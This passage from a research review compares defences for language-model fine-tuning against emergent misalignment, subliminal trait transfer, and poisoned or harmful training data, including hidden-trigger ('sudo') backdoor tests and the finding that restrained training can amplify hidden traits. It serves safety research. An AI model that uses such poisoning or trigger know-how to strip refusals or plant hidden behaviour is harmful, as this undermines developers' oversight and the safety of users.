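Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless answers on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, then discarded any refusals. These examples also left the model more coherent than random ones did.

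LDIFS changed neither column at any of five strengths from 0.01 to 1. The penalty did not even slow learning, so it was probably too weak to show the effect of matching hidden states.

Benign data caused little emergent misalignment in this experiment. After training on correct answers from the same four domains, between 0% and 1.3% of general answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% before. Every result comes from a single run. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment can depend heavily on superficial properties of the data, such as response length.

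### Confining a behaviour to its domain

Varying the strength of the KL penalty shows how closely the general and in-domain effects are linked:

| Penalty strength | Medical: general / in-domain | Legal: general / in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% / 51.7% | 25.3% / 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% / 53.4% | 23.5% / 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% / 52.5% | 18.4% / 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% / 35.8% | 3.0% / 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.6% |

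On medical advice, an anchoring strength of 0.03 halved the general misalignment without reducing what the model learned in the domain. No strength removed nearly all of the general misalignment while leaving the trained behaviour intact.

The choice of anchor prompts probably explains much of this. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights, $u$ and $v$, which raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by $3u+v$ on medical questions and by $3u$ on all others. The weight $u$ represents a general tendency to give harmful answers, which a small change can strengthen, and $v$ represents a tendency to do so only on medical questions.

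The medical training loss depends only on $3u+v$, so its gradient is proportional to $(3,1)$. Gradient descent therefore raises $u$ three times as fast as $v$, and nine-tenths of the increase on medical questions also appears on the others:

| Training | $(u,v)$ | Medical | Other questions | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Penalty on medical questions | (0.6, 0.2) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
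| Strong penalty on other questions | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A penalty on the medical questions can reduce the spread only by reducing what the model learns about medicine. A penalty on other questions removes the general tendency but still lets the model learn the medical one. Real models don't match this example exactly, since a weak penalty on medical data alone did reduce the spread.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used this second arrangement, computing a KL penalty on prompts outside the narrow domain. The model learned the harmful behaviour within the domain without becoming broadly misaligned. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, general misalignment requires a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment and is the more stable solution. The misalignment becomes general after very little training without the penalty.

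The two-weight model behaves similarly. At $(0,5)$ the gradient still points along $(3,1)$, so further training on medical data starts to raise $u$ as soon as the penalty is removed. A proximal penalty would not help here, because the general solution is closer to the aligned model.

One of Kaczér and colleagues' other runs supports the explanation. They let the aligned model answer a random sample of harmless prompts and mixed these answers into the training data. Training on the aligned model's sampled answers approximates a KL(ref‖fine-tuned) penalty, so this run is close to anchoring on general harmless prompts. With 5% of such data, the 32B model gave these results:

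| Training data | No defence: general / in-domain | Aligned model's answers mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.2% / 56.7% | 0.0% / 57.1% |
| Legal | 40.8% / 31.3% | 3.8% / 29.6% |
| Medical | 35.4% / 64.3% | 11.4% / 62.7% |
| Security | 40.8% / 25.3% | 5.3% / 22.0% |

The model kept most of the trained behaviour and lost most of the general misalignment. The KL penalty on the fine-tuning data reduced medical misalignment further, to 2.5%, but also lowered the in-domain figure to 37.7%. A direct test would apply the same KL penalty first to the fine-tuning data and then to the harmless prompts.

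### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that do not mention it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which comes from Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student, which starts from the same base model, on the rest. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

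A developer cannot find such a trait by reading the data, which makes a limit on drift an attractive defence. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose one called liminal training. It adds a KL(ref‖fine-tuned) penalty on the training answers, and the penalty strength depends on training progress $t$, which runs from 0 to 1:

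$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0 & t\le \tau\\[2pt] \lambda_0\,\dfrac{1-t}{1-\tau} & t>\tau\end{cases}$$

$\tau$ is the end of the first epoch. With three epochs and $\lambda_0=1$, the strength stays at 1 for the first third of training and then falls steadily to zero.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA and three random seeds. Besides number lists, they used worked solutions to GSM8K problems written by an animal-loving teacher, after removing wrong answers and any mention of the animal. The table gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points:

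| Training | Probability of the animal, numbers | Probability of the animal, mathematics | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from an unbiased teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased data, no penalty | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased data, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The mathematics results are more convincing than the number-list results, because the paper does not report how well the students learned the number-list task. The trait may have disappeared because the students learned less overall.

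Liminal training also had some failures that the averages don't show. After ordinary training on solutions from a wolf-loving teacher, Gemma-3-4B's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3.1% to 56.6%. With liminal training, it still reached 23.2%. On Llama-3-8B, GSM8K accuracy was 7.3 points lower with liminal training than with ordinary training.

In other cases, ordinary training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal made the student less likely to name that animal. When the teacher favoured elephants, Qwen2.5-3B's probability of naming the elephant fell by 21.5 points after ordinary training but rose by 2.6 points after liminal training. We would expect this smaller change from a KL penalty, which resists movement in either direction.

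### Early and late penalties

Yanagisawa and colleagues also varied the schedule. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-nano wrote solutions to GSM8K problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from them. They then asked the student questions in English and counted the answers in French, averaged over the whole of training:

| Penalty | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
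| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

A penalty applied only in the first epoch kept the student's output in English and preserved about 90% of the accuracy gain, while a constant penalty preserved less than a third. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last-epoch penalty, because the average includes two epochs before that penalty started. Its low accuracy is a clearer disadvantage.

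Surprisingly, the student stayed in English after the first epoch even though the training loss still rewarded French. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not identify a mechanism and tested only one student model on this trait.

A penalty that ends early suits side effects that appear early. Stopping training when the validation loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first epoch, did not prevent the animal preferences, so the students had already acquired them. Benign fine-tuning can damage refusals within ten steps, and ProCon's strong early penalty continued to protect refusals after the penalty ended. A decaying KL penalty on harmful prompts is therefore worth testing as a way to preserve refusals too.

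Emergent misalignment can appear after a model has learned most of its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps while training models on insecure code, and on average 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment. In 71% of the cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A penalty that had faded by the late stages of such a run would offer little protection when the misalignment appeared. General misalignment also returned in the work of Soligo and colleagues, which points to the same risk.

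### When restraint strengthens a hidden trait

Feng and colleagues found that several common ways of restraining fine-tuning make subliminal learning stronger. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA, the most restrictive setting. LoRA had seemed safer for preserving refusals, because training Llama-3.1 on 100 benign examples damaged refusals far less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

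Penalising the size of the weight changes had a similar effect. A rank-256 LoRA student trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues added a tuned weight penalty, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more strongly.

They suggest that restraint favours simple solutions. A restrained student can't fit the lists in many small, separate ways, as a student with many free weights can, so it has to find one compact change that helps with all of them. Adopting the teacher's preference may be such a change. More training data also strengthened the transfer, which fits this account.

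These results do not directly contradict those for liminal training, because a small change in the weights can still change the outputs a lot. But Feng and colleagues also found that increasing the strength of the KL constraint built into DPO again made the hidden trait stronger. DPO learns from pairs of answers rather than from target text, so it is uncertain whether a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning could also strengthen the trait.

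Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate at which each student expressed the trait most strongly. Their figures therefore show how much of the trait a restrained student can acquire, which may be more than it would in an ordinary run.

### Tasks that need changed behaviour

A KL penalty responds to the size of a change in the outputs, and carries no information about whether the developer wants it. To measure the cost, Kaczér and colleagues built a benign arithmetic task called OpSwap, in which familiar symbols take on new meanings. At the first altered level, plus and times trade places, so $4+2$ equals 8. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B:

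| Training | Normal symbols | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% |

With the penalty, the model got better at ordinary arithmetic and learned nothing at all about the altered symbols.

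A complete failure is surprising because a penalty with the stated strength of 0.1 should still let the model learn a new target almost completely. The effective strength may have been much higher, for instance if the code summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the task loss. In that case, a weaker penalty might have let the model learn the new symbols.

The KL penalty did not lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model got no answers exactly right before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Perhaps the difference is that learning Faroese added to what the model knew, while OpSwap required it to give up answers it was already confident in.

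In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B improved less as the penalty grew stronger. Its score rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% at a penalty strength of 0.1, and to 78.3% at 0.3. At a strength of 1, training lowered the score to 61.3%.

Developers can reduce this conflict by computing the penalty on prompts unrelated to the task, or by penalising only one kind of change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, take the second approach. They combine the model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers into a single number that tracks a chosen trait, and write $c$ for how far that number has moved since training began. Their penalty is zero while $c$ stays within a permitted band:

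$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\Big[\max(0,\,c-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\,\tau_{\text{low}}-c)^2\Big]$$

They tested this on number lists from a teacher instructed to behave maliciously. Malice is the kind of safety-relevant trait that Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer. The share of misaligned answers fell from 29.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. However, the developer has to know which trait to look for in order to set up the penalty, and may not have thought to measure the trait hidden in a list of numbers.

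## How do the methods compare in the same tests?

Four papers compare several methods under the same conditions, mostly on harmful or poisoned data. In each paper, the developers' own method led to the fewest harmful answers on average, but no test included more than one of these four methods. The results therefore support a rough ranking of the older methods but do not show which of the four newer ones is best.

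### Results on harmful and poisoned data

Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers, followed by task accuracy where there was a task. Lu and colleagues trained on film reviews, news topics, school mathematics and general instructions. The Yi and Wang groups used the first three, and Goel and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone. All figures are averages over the tasks, harmful shares or models listed.

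| | Lu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, StrongREJECT | Wang and colleagues, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Five models, 3B–8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training data | Four tasks | Three tasks | No task data | Three tasks | Three tasks |
| Harmful share | 10% | 5–25% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Judge | BeaverTails classifier | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-20b | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |
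| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7% / 78.1% | 41.5% / 80.3% | 96.9% | 82.5% / 89.1% | 94.8% / 89.1% |
| Vaccine | 62.5% / 73.3% | – | 88.4% | – | – |
| Booster | 62.3% / 73.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Lisa | 52.5% / 73.5% | 21.2% / 80.7% | 66.5% | – | – |
| Antidote | – | – | 61.6% | – | – |
| Safety examples mixed in | – | 21.3% / 79.1% | – | – | – |
| Secret trigger phrase | – | 11.8% / 80.1% | – | – | – |
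| Safety prompt restored after training | – | 11.0% / 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | 67.5% / 85.8% | 78.2% / 85.8% |
| AsFT | – | – | – | 40.0% / 88.3% | 70.7% / 88.3% |
| Constrained SFT | 25.1% / 76.0% | – | 8.8% | 14.6% / 79.2% | 57.0% / 79.2% |
| The paper's own method | SBR: 5.7% / 78.2% | SafeGrad: 3.9% / 81.9% | Adaptive KL: 5.4% | PACT: 7.1% / 87.6% | PACT: 21.2% / 87.6% |

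Booster, like Vaccine, prepares the model before the user's fine-tuning, and Antidote removes harmful weights after it. Safe LoRA projects the weight update onto directions computed from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model. AsFT uses the same kind of difference in a penalty during training.

Two papers tested Vaccine, Lisa and constrained SFT together, and both ranked them in that order, from weakest to strongest. Neither group had a reason to favor one baseline over another, so this agreement is more convincing than the margin by which any method won. Constrained SFT also had the lowest average among the baselines Wang and colleagues tested.

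The closest comparison between two winning methods comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on film reviews. SBR averaged 6.1% harmful answers across harmful-data shares of 5% to 30%, and SafeGrad averaged 5.8% across shares of 5% to 25%. But ordinary fine-tuning produced 69.0% harmful answers in the SBR test and 45.5% in the SafeGrad test, so the tests were not equally hard. Neither paper gives the aligned model's score before fine-tuning, so it is also unclear how much room for improvement was left.

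Averages can hide how much a method's results vary between models and datasets. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on poisoned GSM8K data, Safe LoRA kept the StrongREJECT score at 0.3%, the same as before training. But accuracy was 72.9%, slightly below the original 73.4%, so the projection had apparently removed the useful learning along with the harm. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on film reviews with Safe LoRA, 92.0% of its answers were harmful, almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT ranged from 1.6% on Llama-3.2-1B to 97.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. PACT never exceeded 12.1% on StrongREJECT, although it reached 29.5% on HarmBench.

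The methods also ranked in the same order in tests with hidden triggers. In the "sudo" test by Lu and colleagues, when requests contained the trigger, 67.2% of answers were harmful with Vaccine, 31.4% with Lisa and 16.9% with constrained SFT. Vaccine did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. In a similar test with a different trigger, Goel and colleagues found average rates of 76.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 32.6% with constrained SFT and 9.9% with their adaptive penalty.

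### Why one method scores 4% and 61%

Constrained SFT appears in three of the four papers, so comparing its scores can show how much they depend on the test. The first row below is the original experiment by Qi and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Harmful examples × epochs | Test prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 × 25 | HEx-PHI | 4.6% |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 300 × 20 | HEx-PHI | 4.3% |
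| Lu and colleagues, film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 × 20 | BeaverTails | 25.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 500 × 3 | StrongREJECT | 61.3% |

The amount of harmful training doesn't explain the differences. The model with the highest score was shown harmful examples 1,500 times, compared with 6,000 times for the model with the lowest. Longer training can still break a defence. In a run by Lu and colleagues, some methods failed as early as the fifth epoch, while SBR remained effective for all 50 epochs.

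Results depend on the model, but the ranking of models differs between studies. In the GSM8K test by Wang and colleagues, constrained SFT did best on Qwen2.5-7B (10.9%) and worst on Llama-3.1-8B. Goel and colleagues found the reverse, with 13.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Other methods depend on the model even more. In a single experiment by Yi and colleagues, the secret trigger phrase gave 6.0% harmful answers on Llama-3-8B and 42.1% on Qwen2.5-7B.

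A missing warm-up is a plausible reason for the poor scores. Leaving it out of the original experiment raised the share of harmful answers to 29.1%. Lu and colleagues don't describe a warm-up or report their values of $\beta$, and their four results, from 20.7% to 30.1%, are close to the figure without warm-up. Wang and colleagues don't mention a warm-up either. They trained with two examples per step, so even the original ten warm-up steps would have covered only 20 examples, compared with 640 in Qi and colleagues' runs on conversation summaries.

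Results at higher learning rates support the same conclusion. Goel and colleagues report that constrained SFT degrades sharply at these rates on Qwen2.5-3B, while their own method stays stable. A few large early steps can damage the model before the constraint takes effect.

The choice of test prompts can change the score more than anything else here, enough to make a method look effective on one benchmark and ineffective on another. The same Qwen2.5-7B model, trained with constrained SFT on poisoned GSM8K and scored by the same judge, gave harmful answers to 10.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts, 30.5% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 80.0% of the HarmBench prompts.

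Goel and colleagues also appear to have tested their models on the requests they had trained on, since they trained on 300 examples from HEx-PHI and describe the benchmark as having 300 prompts. Such overlap makes the test harsher for an undefended model and favours the adaptive method, whose KL penalty then acts on the test prompts themselves. On four other sets of harmful prompts, the adaptive method still beat constrained SFT on average, but its lead on HarmBench was only 1.4 points, compared with 4.0 on HEx-PHI by the same measure.

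The effect of the judge is harder to isolate because the papers that use different judges also differ in almost everything else. Goel and colleagues name gpt-oss-20b as the judge in one appendix and GPT-4 in another. If it was gpt-oss-20b, one version of their method used the same model to set the penalty during training and to grade the result, so any systematic error in that model's judgments would affect both. The size of the benefit also depends on which of their two measures is used. On Phi-3.5-mini, the adaptive method had an ASR of 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for constrained SFT, but their harmful scores were 0.133 and 0.140, respectively.

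The main experiments in that paper also compare different kinds of training. Constrained SFT updated all the weights, while the adaptive method used LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA did much less damage than full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, so some of the adaptive method's lead may come from LoRA. But LoRA can't explain much of the protection, because ordinary LoRA training on harmful data can also remove a model's refusals.

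Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Lu and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for SBR but used the published settings for Lisa, Vaccine and Booster, which other researchers had chosen for different models and data. Wang and colleagues picked PACT's penalty strength because it gave the best safety, and they don't describe a similar search for the baselines.

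Even task accuracy can't be compared directly between papers. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 56.6% of GSM8K problems in the test by Wang and colleagues and 89.2% in the test by Goel and colleagues, probably because they prompted the model or extracted its answers differently. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to raise accuracy by 25 points in the first paper and lower it by 15 in the second, although the first also had harmful examples in the training data. Constrained SFT left accuracy at 56.0% in the first paper, almost the same as before fine-tuning, but Lu and colleagues found that it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B to 88.0%, five points above ordinary fine-tuning.

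### What happens as the harmful share rises

A fine-tuning service doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful, so its defence has to work across different proportions. The first two rows below come from Lu and colleagues and the next three from Yi and colleagues, and all five use film reviews. The last two come from Wang and colleagues, who trained on news topics and tested on HarmBench.

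| Method and model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 25.9% | 29.9% | – | 33.3% |
| SBR, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | – | 7.3% |
| Secret trigger phrase, Gemma-3-4B | 5.0% | 11.1% | 20.2% | 22.5% | – |
| Safety prompt restored, Gemma-3-4B | 3.7% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 19.7% | – |
| SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.2% | – |
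| Constrained SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 45.5% | – | – | – |
| PACT, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 13.5% | – | – | – |

SafeGrad and SBR both compute their penalty on harmful prompts from outside the training data, so extra harmful examples in the user's data do not dilute it. Both methods' scores stayed nearly flat as the harmful share of the user's data grew. SBR had its worst result on Gemma-1.1-7B, where its score rose from 4.2% to 10.3% as the harmful share went from 5% to 30%. At a share of 5%, the methods tested on Gemma-3-4B scored about the same. Mixing in safety examples gave 3.1% there, slightly better than SafeGrad, but it failed badly at higher shares.

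Without a defence, fine-tuning on a small share of harmful examples does almost as much damage as fine-tuning on a larger share. In the news-topic test, ordinary fine-tuning led to 8.0% harmful answers with clean data, 93.0% with 5% harmful examples and 95.0% with 10%. When Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 82.4% with a 1% share and 83.1% with a 9% share.

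Their comparison of defences on the same mixtures needs checking, though. Constrained SFT gave 7.4% harmful answers on average, and the adaptive method gave 3.9%. But in 14 of the 15 results for the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between them is exactly 4.00 points. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a constant difference, so the published figures may contain an error.

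### Comparisons on purely benign data

Only two of the four papers tested the finished models' safety after training on clean data. With clean data, Lu and colleagues measured only how far the weights and hidden states moved in ordinary fine-tuning, and Yi and colleagues measured only how the gradients aligned. Each result in the table is the ASR followed by task accuracy. The GSM8K results come from Goel and colleagues, who tested safety on HEx-PHI, and the AGNEWS result comes from Wang and colleagues, who used HarmBench.

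| Clean training data and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3.5-mini | 29.0% / 65.8% | 22.3% / 69.0% | Adaptive KL: 19.0% / 69.6% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% / 73.6% | 3.7% / 75.1% | Adaptive KL: 2.7% / 77.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.7% / 62.8% | 1.3% / 65.0% | Adaptive KL: 1.0% / 65.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% / 74.1% | 12.7% / 79.3% | Adaptive KL: 11.7% / 78.5% |
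| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% / 66.6% | 20.0% / 72.9% | Adaptive KL: 13.3% / 70.2% |
| AGNEWS, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% / 90.9% | 7.5% / 90.2% | PACT: 6.0% / 88.6% |

On GSM8K, constrained SFT and the adaptive penalty both averaged 72.2% accuracy, but their average ASRs were 12.0% and 9.5%, respectively. Most of the ASR difference comes from Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B. On each of the other three models, the methods differ by at most three answers out of 300. On Qwen2.5-3B, constrained SFT did worse than no defence.

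Clean training on AGNEWS did almost no damage, so this test can hardly rank the methods. The ASRs of all five ways of training were within three points of each other, compared with a range of 13.5% to 95.0% when 10% of the data was harmful. On the clean data, PACT had the lowest ASR and the lowest accuracy. AsFT had the highest of both, with an ASR of 9.0% and an accuracy of 91.3%, while Safe LoRA had an ASR of 8.0%.

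A good ranking on poisoned data also doesn't guarantee a good one on clean data. Constrained SFT was the strongest of the older methods in the table of harmful and poisoned results, but it did almost nothing in Liu and colleagues' test on clean conversation summaries, where LookAhead Tuning prevented most of the damage. In Qi and colleagues' runs on the same dataset, a warm-up alone prevented most of the damage. None of the four papers lists ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up as a separate baseline, so a user with clean data can't tell from them whether any of these methods works better than a warm-up alone.

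### Which models the tests cover

The four papers tested ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5-7B appears in all four. Size has no clear effect within this range. On poisoned GSM8K, constrained SFT did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-3.2-1B, while PACT scored about 1% on both. Extrapolating these results to models ten or a hundred times larger would be risky. Kaczér and colleagues did find that a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data worked about as well at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but they measured emergent misalignment rather than lost refusals.

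All ten are chat models that answer directly, and the tests count harmful replies to single requests. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so a constraint on the first five tokens may come too early to protect its refusals. An agent that uses tools can do harm through its actions without writing anything a text classifier would flag. It may also encounter a dangerous instruction partway through a task, such as on a web page, whereas SBR's anchor prompts are short questions from a user. A comparison for agents would need anchor prompts that include tool outputs and a judge that checks what the agent did.
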